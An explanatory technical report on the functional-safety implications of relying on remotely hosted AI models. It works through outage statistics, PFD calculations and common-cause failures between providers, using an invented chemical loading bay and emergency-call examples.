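# Safety functions that depend on remotely hosted AI models

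## Safety functions and hosted models: the basic ideas

A safety function is an action that brings or keeps equipment in a safe state when a specified hazard arises, such as closing a valve when gas escapes. In most plants, a simple device on the site starts that action, such as a pressure switch, a gas detector or a programmable controller. Some newer systems rely instead on a hosted model, an AI model that runs on another company's computers and returns its output over a network. The company that serves the model is the provider. The operator, the organisation that runs the protected system, is still responsible for its safety but does not control whether or how quickly the model responds, whether it is still the model that was tested, or how long access will last.

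Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on protective systems, describes the doubts engineers had about programmable controllers when they arrived in the 1980s. Engineers found software harder to check than wired relays, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and later modifications could easily introduce new ones. Industry came to accept the controllers under IEC 61508, a standard first published in 1998. Hosted models raise all of the same doubts and a new one, because unlike the controllers they are neither on the operator's site nor owned by the operator.

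### The loading bay

In an invented example, road tankers take on a hazardous chemical at a loading bay. Cameras send a frame every 5 seconds to a hosted vision model, which classifies whether the frame shows a release. After two consecutive positive results, a local controller closes a valve, which takes 8 seconds. An unstopped release causes harm 30 seconds after it begins. The operator expects a real release once in five years and wants the safety function to fail on no more than one release in a hundred.

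The system waits for two positive answers in a row to reduce false alarms. At one frame every 5 seconds, the model processes 17,280 frames a day, or about 31.5 million for each real release. If it wrongly reported a release in one frame out of 10,000 and a single positive answer closed the valve, loading would stop without cause nearly twice a day, and staff would soon switch the system off. Requiring two in a row would cut that to about once in 16 years if errors in successive frames were independent. They won't be, because a cloud of steam that produces one false positive will probably still be there 5 seconds later, so the true rate lies somewhere between those figures. Waiting for the second answer takes 5 of the 30 seconds.

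### Demands, failures and time

A demand is an occasion when the hazard arises and the safety function is needed. At the bay, a demand is a real release, which happens 0.2 times a year on average. The safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm, which at the bay means that the valve is closed.

The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the function fails to act when a demand occurs. The bay's target PFD is 0.01. Multiplying it by the demand rate gives the rate of releases that go unstopped:

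0.2 per year × 0.01 = 0.002 per year

That is one in 500 years, against one in five years with no protection at all.

Every cause of failure counts towards the PFD. Because a release can start at any moment, the share of time for which the function is out of order counts, and so does the share of releases that a running model fails to recognise. The target covers the whole chain from camera to valve. If the parts fail independently with small probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is very nearly p₁ + p₂ + …. A valve that stuck on one demand in 200 would use up half of the bay's allowance, leaving the other half for the model and the rest of the chain.

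Engineers sort these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table lists the bands as Lundteigen presents them and adds what each one means for the loading bay.

| Level | PFD | Average time between unstopped releases at the bay |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | over 50 years, up to 500 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | over 500 years, up to 5,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | over 5,000 years, up to 50,000 |
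| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | over 50,000 years, up to 500,000 |

These bands apply to functions with less than one demand a year on average, including the bay's. For functions with more frequent demands, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. A PFD of exactly 0.01 is the lowest that falls in SIL 1.

As Lundteigen explains, each SIL combines a PFD target with requirements for hardware design, software and working procedures, because PFD leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data. These requirements get stricter as the level rises. The bay could meet the PFD target and still not earn the rating, since the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI.

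The remaining quantity is process safety time, the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harm if nothing intervenes. At the bay it is 30 seconds. In a note to its definition, *Process Safety Time*, the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA says that the protective system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. For the bay, the worst case is a release that starts just after a camera has taken a frame. The camera takes its next two frames 5 and 10 seconds into the release. The valve needs 8 seconds, so it must start to move by second 22. That leaves 12 seconds for the second of these frames to reach the provider, for the model to process it and for the answer to come back and start the valve.

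### What happens between the camera and the valve

An API, or application programming interface, is an agreed way for one program to send requests to another. An API call is one such request and its reply. At the bay, software on the site makes one call for each frame. It sends the frame with the name of the model, a written instruction to check whether the frame shows a release, and a key that identifies the account.

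The camera sends the request over the site's own network and internet connection. The request may then pass through servers belonging to the integrator, the firm that assembled the system, which are often in a cloud company's data centre. At the provider, a router assigns the request to a machine, safety classifiers may screen it, and the model generates an answer. The answer returns to the local controller, which counts consecutive positives and drives the valve, the actuator in this chain. A plant engineer can physically reach and test only the equipment at the two ends of the path.

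The provider may also be a different company from the model's developer. Amazon and Google, for example, both serve Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how responsibility spreads along such chains, with each party generally able to see and control only the components it manages. If the valve at the bay failed to close, the operator could inspect the cameras and the controller the same afternoon, but it would have to ask other companies for their records of everything in between.

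A call can also return an error instead of an answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able since July 2026 to set a hard monthly spending limit, after which affected requests return an error code. Someone in the accounts department could set a limit to control spending and stop the bay's answers before the month ends. Providers also limit requests per minute, but this is less of a concern for a single bay, which makes 12 calls a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 5,000 for the lowest listed tier of customers.

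The model name in a request affects whether later requests go to the same model. A pinned version is a name, traditionally with a date in it, which the provider says refers to one fixed model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer model. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that switch automatically to each new stable version. OpenAI's chat-latest alias points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use, and operators of safety functions have good reason to follow that advice.

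A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, as pinned. OpenAI lists only one undated name for GPT-6 Astra, which accepts images and so could in principle do the bay's job. An integrator has to look up each provider's naming rule and check it again when it changes.

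Even a pinned model's behaviour can change. Anthropic promises not to alter a pinned model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, but warns that changes to the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A difference that is minor for most customers could still matter for a safety function that acts on two consecutive positives.

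### Three roles for the model

How much a missing or wrong answer matters depends on what the model's answer is used for. At the loading bay, the answer triggers the valve to close without a person checking it first, so a missing answer leaves the valve open and a wrong one can cause a needless shutdown.

The same arrangement can exist in software that controls no machinery. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's employees, which sends messages to an outside AI service to check for a mental-health crisis. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, the service returns a positive result, and ordinary stress leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh focus on this false alarm, but if the service failed to answer, the opposite error would occur and a real crisis would get no response.

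In an advisory role, the model informs a person, who then acts. A warning based on the bay's cameras might appear on a control-room screen, leaving whoever is on shift to close the valve. This is often safer when there is time to check the warning. At the bay, the model's delay and the person's reaction can take at most 12 seconds together. Someone who has to notice a warning, judge it and press a button in that time will usually press the button just because the warning appeared. Unless that person has some other view of the bay, the PFD still depends on the model, and now also on the person's attention.

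The model can also add a warning to protection that works without it. Suppose the bay has a gas detector wired directly to the valve, and this arrangement meets the target PFD of 0.01 by itself. The cameras only provide an extra alarm. If the provider suddenly stops service, the bay loses some margin but still meets its target. The operator gives the cameras no safety credit, which means attributing none of the required risk reduction to them in the calculation.

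This last arrangement is much the easiest to defend, but it is unstable. Suppose the camera alarm would fail on one release in ten if it were connected to the valve. This does no harm while the detector is in place. Some years later, the detector reaches the end of its service life. Because the cameras have worked well and money is short, the site connects the camera alarm to the valve instead of replacing the detector. Although the model is the same and performs no worse, unstopped releases now occur at a rate of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, which is ten times the rate the operator set out to allow.

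A person who walks round the bay every hour cannot stop a release that does its damage in 30 seconds, but can find a worn hose or dripping coupling before it causes one. If staff stop patrolling because cameras monitor the bay, the PFDs in the calculation stay the same, but the number of demands rises, and so does the number of releases that get through. Staff also lose practice, so they miss what the AI misses and forget how to run the equipment manually. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists this risk as "AI dependency".

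An operator can check for this by crossing the model out on the system drawing and looking for anything else that would close the valve within 30 seconds. If there is nothing, the model is the trigger, even if the project file still describes it as an additional alarm.

### Deployments in emergency call handling

Public examples of a hosted model directly operating industrial equipment are hard to find. For local control, CISA describes lightweight models that run on the site's own controllers. The better-known cases of hosted models in safety functions come from emergency call centres, where the safe outcome is that a caller is connected to someone who can send help.

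Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centres for 911, the North American emergency number, are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only piloting or evaluating it, so the share that depends on a model today must be smaller. The 740 professionals who responded thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Peluso (2026), in *Reimagining 911*, describes the new tools as AI-assisted and cloud-based, which suggests that many of the models run outside the call centre. There is little public information about hosting and fallback in individual cities, so some statements about them are inferences.

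Boulder, Colorado, is the clearest case of an outside supplier. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that the city's police department chose an AI agent powered by Axon, a police-technology company, to answer its non-emergency line, so the agent is probably hosted outside the department. It is meant to give dispatchers more time for urgent calls. If it stopped working, routine calls would presumably return to those dispatchers, and the department would need enough of them to handle both kinds of call.

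The emergency centre for the Salt Lake Valley in Utah planned to start a similar assistant on 4 December 2026. It takes routine non-emergency calls, while trained dispatchers continue to handle 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. It is unclear who hosts the model. If the model became unavailable, the 911 line should be unaffected, apart from any routine calls that overflow to the same staff. The weak point is a caller who rings the routine number with a real emergency. The assistant then has to recognise the danger and pass the call on, which makes it part of a safety function.

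Seattle's fire department went further and used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Residents therefore had no occasion to ask where the model ran or what the department would do without it. The model's role is also uncertain. If it advised call-takers during calls, losing it could change what happens to the patient, whereas an outage would only delay quality control if supervisors read the analysis the next day.

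New Orleans comes closest to letting a model act alone. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that the city uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when human call-takers are unavailable. The task is narrow, and most such calls probably concern a crash that dispatchers already know about. But a call about a second crash nearby looks much like the rest, and no person is free to notice the difference. It is again unclear whether the model runs outside the city's systems. Without the model, callers would presumably wait for the next free call-taker when the centre has the fewest people to spare.

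## How often hosted models are unavailable, and what that does to a safety function

At the loading bay, a missing answer leaves the valve open, so the PFD depends on how often the hosted model is unavailable. Availability is the share of time a service works, and the large providers publish it on status pages, usually for the previous 90 days.

### Availability since 2021

OpenAI (2026) reported that its APIs were available 99.99% of the time from December 2025 to March 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which took its figures from the status pages on 4 September 2026, gives 99.94% for the 90 days to that date. Anthropic's API has a weaker record, though it improved over the year. It was available for about 99.05% of the 90 days to late April, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) describes as substandard for enterprises. Anthropic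 (2026) reported 99.17% on 10 June, 99.46% by 26 August and 99.5% by 4 September.

The chat apps were available slightly less often than the APIs. In the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours (99.64% uptime) and the Claude app for about 13 (99.4%). The bay would call an API, so the API figures apply.

More recently, Anthropic (2026) logged four incidents affecting its API or the models on it between 3 and 16 November. They lasted 4 minutes, 14 minutes, 73 minutes and about two and a half hours. Together they covered 1.2% of the fortnight, but they mostly raised error rates without stopping every request, so the average customer lost less than that.

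*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) provides a historical baseline. It uses every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. The data cover eight services and go back to February 2021 for the oldest. Average availability was 99.82% for OpenAI's API and 99.92% for Anthropic's. Each had no outage on more than 92% of days, but on its worst day OpenAI's API was available only 80.57% of the time.

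Since then, OpenAI's unavailability has fallen from 0.18% to 0.06%, while Anthropic's has risen from 0.08% to 0.5%. Chu and colleagues had already seen Anthropic's services getting worse after April 2024 and suggested that product launches and rising demand were responsible. When Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) collected the incident reports again in January 2025 for *FAILS*, Anthropic's total had risen from 141 to 225 in little more than four months.

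User complaints show a similar pattern. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, its website for reporting services that aren't working. It counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026), four AI apps had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2.

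That count probably exaggerates the decline. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so its median for the whole period is low. An outage of the same size will also draw more complaints as the number of users grows. The reports concern the apps more than the APIs, but they do show that customers noticed the trouble at Anthropic and that it was not just a result of more diligent record-keeping.

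### From availability to probability of failure on demand

If releases occur independently of outages, unavailability adds directly to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). An API that is available 99.5% of the time adds 0.005.

The site's internet connection has to work at the same time, and the availabilities of independent links in series multiply. Suppose the connection works 99.9% of the time:

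0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994

At 99.4% availability, missing answers account for 0.006 of the bay's allowed failure probability of 0.01, even if the model never misjudges a frame. With 0.2 releases a year, 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.0012 a year go unstopped for this reason alone, or one in about 830 years. The operator accepts 0.002 a year from all causes. Adding an integrator's server with 99.9% availability would lower the chain's availability to 99.3%.

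That leaves 0.004 for failures of the cameras, the controller and the valve, and for releases that the model fails to recognise while it is available. A valve that sticks on one demand in 200 would bring the total to 0.011, so the bay would miss its target even if the model recognised every release while it was available.

The choice of provider and period changes the answer a great deal. The table considers the API alone, without the internet connection.

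| API and period | Availability | Downtime per 90 days | Added to PFD | Share of the bay's 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes | 0.0001 | 1% |
| OpenAI, 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours | 0.0006 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours | 0.005 | 50% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours | 0.0095 | 95% |

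An operator who did this calculation for Anthropic's API in April would have rejected the design, but might have gone ahead with it in September. The published figure covers only the last 90 days, while a loading bay runs for many years, so it is safer to use the worst period in a long record than the latest one.

On these numbers, OpenAI's API is well within the bay's allowance. Whether that holds in practice depends on how well the published figure matches the availability any single customer gets.

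### What an aggregate figure can hide

OpenAI states beside its availability figures that they combine all tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. Its API figure covers 12 components. If one component failed for 24 hours in a 90-day window and the other eleven never failed, customers of that component would have had 98.9% availability. The published figure would be 99.91% if it is a plain average.

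Failures of a single model are common. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates for Opus 4.5* (2026) records nearly six hours of raised error rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on 20 July 2026. A year earlier, a faulty code change at OpenAI disrupted one small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for about 20 minutes. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the change went to servers meant mainly for low-priority work, which turned out to be running some production models too. Between 12 and 24 August 2026, Anthropic logged new incidents affecting its API or models on nine of the thirteen days. Most of the entries named particular models, so customers using different models could have had very different availability.

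Reliability also varies with the customer's tier. OpenAI (2026) reports that an incident on 2 June 2026 slowed API requests from pay-as-you-go and priority customers. Anthropic's separate service for government showed 100% availability over 90 days, compared with 99.46% for its ordinary API. The government service may run on better-protected equipment or carry less traffic.

Then there is the question of what counts as an outage. Chu and colleagues explain that companies such as OpenAI distinguish a major outage, which most users experience, from a partial one, which a relatively small fraction do. The formula for a day's availability gives each minute of partial outage a weight of only 0.3:

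availability = 1 − (major minutes + 0.3 × partial minutes) / 1,440

That weighting is reasonable as an average over all customers, but it doesn't describe a customer in the affected fraction. All 25 outages that Chu and colleagues recorded for Anthropic's API were partial. Counting those minutes in full lowers its availability from 99.92% to 99.72%, and the same change lowers OpenAI's from 99.82% to 99.58%. If Anthropic's figure for September 2026 uses this weighting and all the outages behind it were partial, the reported 0.5% of downtime could be as much as 1.7%, more than the bay's whole allowance, for a customer affected by every outage.

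Availability figures may miss some failures. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that serve openly published models, found replies that carried the standard status code for success but contained an error message. A provider that measures availability by status codes would count such a reply as a success. Worse, a carelessly designed controller could treat any reply without the word "release", including an error message, as a sign that all is well.

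Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, added up the hours in which something that developers use was not working properly. The registry draws on status pages, archives and user reports for 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours totalled 838 hours for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI, or a little over 5% of the period in each case. These totals overstate the loss for the bay because they include faults in coding tools and in models that the bay would never call.

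The true figure for one customer of Anthropic is probably between 0.5% and 5%, and the range for a customer of OpenAI is even wider. The operator can measure its own figure by logging whether each call returns a usable answer. The bay makes about 1.56 million calls in 90 days, so this log would give a far more accurate figure than any status page.

### What fails, and how providers find out

Wu found that 95% of providers' status reports on outages gave no cause. In the rest, the most common causes were a fault at an upstream cloud company (27%), a new deployment or configuration (20%) and too much demand (19%).

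*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a company platform that serves AI models. Engineers sorted the incidents by hand into four categories, and when they labelled 31 of them a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. About 60% of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it. Of those, about 40% were timeouts, and another 29% happened because the engine ran out of some resource. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines caused 20% of all incidents, wrong model settings 16% and operational mistakes 4%.

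About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, a network address where the provider serves a model. This is a success for Microsoft because the fault did not spread, but a customer of that endpoint may lose the service completely while the provider's overall availability barely changes. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. An endpoint may not be down for all of that time, but these durations are far longer than the hour or so that is typical on public status pages.

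Microsoft's monitors detected about 74% of the incidents before any customer complained, which leaves 41 serious incidents in three months that they did not catch first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with those in its other cloud services. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others, and the AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which explains part of the difference, so a mature API should do better.

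Chen and colleagues also classified the symptoms of the severe AI incidents. Half were degraded performance and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned invalid output, which users often had to notice for themselves.

The thresholds in these monitors suit ordinary customers. Chen and colleagues reproduce one that raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail over an hour. With steady traffic, a complete outage of two minutes would not trigger it, though a release at the bay does its damage in 30 seconds. Ranganathan and colleagues add that monitoring is weakest on endpoints with little traffic. If the bay were one of the few customers of an older model, its 12 calls a minute might be most of that model's traffic, and the provider might not notice that they were failing.

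### Long outages and short ones

Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. According to OpenAI's account of the outage, the update restarted a network service, which deleted the servers' routes. The API error rate was about 5% two hours later and then peaked at about 25%. The API took nearly 13 hours to recover fully, until 12:30 the next afternoon, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections. Two weeks later, a mistaken routing rule made most requests to the company's chat-completions endpoint fail for 13 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025).

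An error rate of 25% would not cost the bay a quarter of its protection. In the worst case the cameras take frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds into a release. If the model answers within 2 seconds, all four answers can arrive by second 22, the latest moment at which the valve can start to close. Suppose each call fails with probability 0.25, independently of the others, and a missing answer breaks the run of two positives that the controller needs. The chance that no two successive calls succeed is

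0.25⁴ + 4 × 0.75 × 0.25³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25² = 0.156

where the terms cover no successful call, exactly one, and two that are not next to each other. So the bay would miss about 16% of releases. If the controller skipped missing answers instead of treating them as negatives, it would fail only when fewer than two of the four calls succeeded, which happens about 5% of the time. That is a large gain from a small change in the controller's logic.

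With the stricter controller, six hours at a 25% error rate affected the bay about as much as 56 minutes of total outage. The routing mistake was equivalent to at most 13 minutes. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. On the morning of 10 June, most of OpenAI's major models were working again by 9:40 but others took until 12:30, so some customers may have been losing most of their calls while others lost none.

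The length of each outage matters, even when total downtime is the same. An availability of 99.4% means 778 minutes of downtime in 90 days. If that downtime came as one-second interruptions spread over the period, the bay would lose no time, because an interruption shorter than 5 seconds removes at most one frame and the controller still gets two consecutive answers in time. In an outage of several minutes, the bay loses almost exactly as much time as the outage lasts.

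Very long outages are easier to deal with, provided somebody acts. Suppose staff stop loading once the model has failed to answer for 10 minutes. If all 778 minutes of downtime come in one outage, the bay is exposed for only the first 10, which adds about 0.00008 to the PFD, but the operator loses nearly 13 hours of loading. If the same downtime comes as 78 outages of 10 minutes, the service returns each time just as staff are about to stop loading, so the downtime still adds the full 0.006 to the PFD.

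Most recorded outages are long enough for such a rule to help. Chu and colleagues found that the median incident took 1.23 hours to resolve for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's, and that more than 90% of incidents at each provider ended within 10 hours. The disruptions in Wu's registry average 5.1 hours at OpenAI and 2.8 hours at Anthropic, but the registry excludes disruptions shorter than an hour, for which a 10-minute rule is weakest.

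Staff can't rely on the status page to tell them when to stop. In the April 2024 ChatGPT outage that Chu and colleagues reconstruct, user complaints began to climb at about 17:30, and OpenAI began investigating at 17:56. Notebookcheck saw the same delay on 3 September 2026, when several providers had trouble within hours of each other. On 14 August 2026, some users couldn't reach Anthropic's status page at all because of an invalid security certificate. The bay's controller makes a call every 5 seconds, so it can raise the alarm much sooner than a status page would.

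### Outages during working hours

The sums so far use the same probabilities for every hour. But a release is most likely while a tanker is loading, and outages are more common at some times than others. Chu and colleagues found more incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on weekdays than at weekends, with a peak from 08:00 to 16:00 Pacific time. In Ookla's data, disruption at Claude clusters around surges in demand and launches of new models.

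Suppose the bay is in California and loads only on weekdays from 08:00 to 16:00. That is 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. If half of all downtime falls in those hours, the contribution to the PFD is

0.006 × 0.5 × 168/40 = 0.0126

The outages alone now exceed the bay's target, although the monthly average is still 99.4%. The share of one half is an assumption, but a mild one given the pattern Chu and colleagues describe.

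A bay in Rotterdam with the same working hours would be better off, since the Pacific peak runs from 17:00 to 01:00 there. It would still have been affected by OpenAI's outage in June 2025, when the worst six hours lasted from 11:00 to 17:00 local time.

Emergency call centres have a harder version of this problem. In New Orleans, AI screens some crash calls only when no call-taker is free, so it needs to be available at the busiest times. A storm that causes many crashes can also damage the centre's internet connection, so the demand and the outage can have the same cause. The remedy is simpler for the loading bay, where the operator can use the log of calls to the model to calculate availability for loading hours alone and put that figure into the PFD.

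## Why a backup provider can fail at the same time

An operator can pay a second provider to take over when the first stops answering. On paper this almost removes the problem. The loading bay's route to its first provider, including the internet connection, is unavailable 0.6% of the time. Suppose the bay reaches the backup over a separate mobile connection, and that this whole route is unavailable 0.4% of the time. If the two routes fail independently, both are down for

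0.006 × 0.004 = 0.000024

of the time, or about 3 minutes in 90 days. Missing answers would then take up 0.24% of the bay's allowed PFD of 0.01, instead of 60%.

Multiplying the outage probabilities of the two routes is valid only if an outage on one makes an outage on the other no more likely. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption, because one event disables several components that the designers counted as independent. On 3 September 2026, three large AI companies had outages on the same morning, and two of the outages may have had the same cause.

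### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude failed first, at about 13:23 UTC (06:23 in California), according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Status posts collected in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) show that Anthropic announced within 20 minutes that it had identified the cause, but did not deploy a fix for the newest models until 16:06. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, went down at 13:30.

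OpenAI's problems began more than an hour later, when a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI fixed that error at about 15:17, but a second period of errors followed, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records that OpenAI declared the incident over at 16:55.

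| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | API among the services listed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Yes | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Yes | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55, with a first fix at 15:17 | No | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' timelines and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. This count includes the time between OpenAI's first fix and the second period of errors. If ChatGPT worked normally during that time, the overlap was shorter. Only the first 34 minutes of overlap are certain. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching entry in Google's service history.

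The loading bay could have lost both its providers, depending on which two it had chosen. With Claude as the first and Grok as the backup, it could have had trouble with both for 2 hours and 46 minutes. With OpenAI as the backup, it might have been fine, because OpenAI logged the incident against ChatGPT and Codex and not against the API that the bay would call. But Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), from Duke University's IT office, refers more broadly to applications and services that rely on OpenAI models, so some API customers may have had errors too. Anthropic listed only its larger models, Opus, Fable and Mythos, as affected, so a bay using one of the smaller Claude models might have had no trouble.

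The case for a shared cause is strongest for Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them, and Anthropic is one of its tenants. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, so a failure at that site alone would not easily explain why Grok stopped. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, and Musk, in a post quoted by the software developer Willison, said that SpaceXAI had moved its own training there. A failure at the second site, or in something that both sites share, could have affected both companies.

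The timing also suggests a shared cause. If Anthropic's incidents start at random, at roughly the August rate of one a day, the chance of one starting within 7 minutes before or after a given Grok outage is 14/1,440, or about 1%. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Losing Memphis would therefore have removed only part of its capacity, which is consistent with error rates rising on some models but not others. A shared cause is likely, but when the news site Engadget covered the outages in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether its fault was related to Memphis.

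OpenAI's part looks more like coincidence. The published uptimes of the Claude and ChatGPT apps imply about 3 minutes of chance overlap in 90 days. Since outages last much longer than that, this average would mean one 34-minute overlap about every three years, or one 93-minute overlap every seven or eight. Both companies have more incidents during Californian working hours, which makes chance overlaps more frequent than this estimate. ITPro reports another theory from users on X, that people locked out of Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. A routing error doesn't sound like overload, though a surge could have contributed to the second period of errors. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident, but only Anthropic and SpaceXAI can answer the question about Memphis.

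### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers usually handle this problem with the beta-factor method, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear reactors. The method separates a component's independent failures from those that share a cause with its partner's failures, and beta (β) is the fraction that share a cause. The standard version assumes two identical components. Because the bay's routes differ, β here is the fraction of the backup's downtime that has the same cause as downtime on the first route.

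If the routes are unavailable for fractions u₁ and u₂ of the time, both are down for

βu₂ + (u₁ − βu₂)(1 − β)u₂

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance overlap of whatever remains. With u₁ = 0.006, u₂ = 0.004 and β = 10%, this gives

0.0004 + 0.0056 × 0.0036 = 0.00042

which is more than 17 times the figure for independent routes.

| β | Both routes down | Share of the bay's allowed PFD | Compared with independent routes |
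|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000024 | 0.24% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.000064 | 0.64% | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 0.00042 | 4.2% | 17.5 times |
| 30% | 0.0012 | 12% | 51 times |
| 100% | 0.004 | 40% | 167 times |

The backup is still well worth having, because at a β of 10% the bay is without answers about one-fourteenth as often as with a single provider. But the shared term now makes up nearly the whole total, so halving the first provider's unavailability to 0.003 would lower the joint figure only from 0.00042 to 0.00041. To lower it much further, the operator has to find and remove what the two routes share.

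Engineers can estimate β for on-site equipment by inspecting it. They can use a method in IEC 61508 to score, for example, whether two sensors have separate cables and whether different people maintain them. This typically gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Nobody can yet do the same for two AI providers, because customers can't trace the providers' cables or read their contracts with suppliers.

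Past outages are a poor basis for estimating β. ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours in the 90 days to 4 September 2026, and between 34 and 93 minutes of that coincided with Claude's outage. Dividing the overlap by ChatGPT's total downtime gives a naive β of 7% to 19%. But all of the overlap came from one morning, the 90-day period was chosen because of that morning, and the calculation counts any coincidence as a shared cause. The figures also cover the apps rather than the APIs. A longer record would contain few such events. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. The events would also be hard to sort by cause, since providers' status reports rarely give one.

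Even a good estimate could go out of date quickly. Musk has described Anthropic's arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. An operator who paired Claude with Grok in April 2026 would have had two providers with no known data centre in common. By June, although nothing at the loading bay had changed, at least one company was providing data-centre space to both.

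The practical approach is to calculate with a pessimistic β and check whether the design still meets its target. The bay's design does, because even a β of 30% uses only 12% of its allowance. A function that needed a PFD below 0.001 would fail the same test even if missing answers were the only failures counted.

### What two providers can share

Two providers can depend on the same cloud company's network even if they use different data centres. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure company that OpenAI does not name was doing routine maintenance when its automated system extended the work to the wrong devices and removed network routes. Error rates rose for ChatGPT, the API and Codex from 07:44 Pacific time. Service first recovered at 11:16, but the infrastructure company's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic there.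 Full recovery took until 14:26. A backup model on the same network would have been exposed to the first failure if it was in the same region, and might have lost traffic in the second even if it was in another region.

Anthropic had a smaller outage of this kind for two and a half hours on 3 October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* attributes it to an error at an upstream provider that exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own infrastructure. The supplier's error alone might have done less harm. Two AI companies with the same supplier can therefore be affected differently by the same event, which is another reason β is hard to guess from a list of suppliers.

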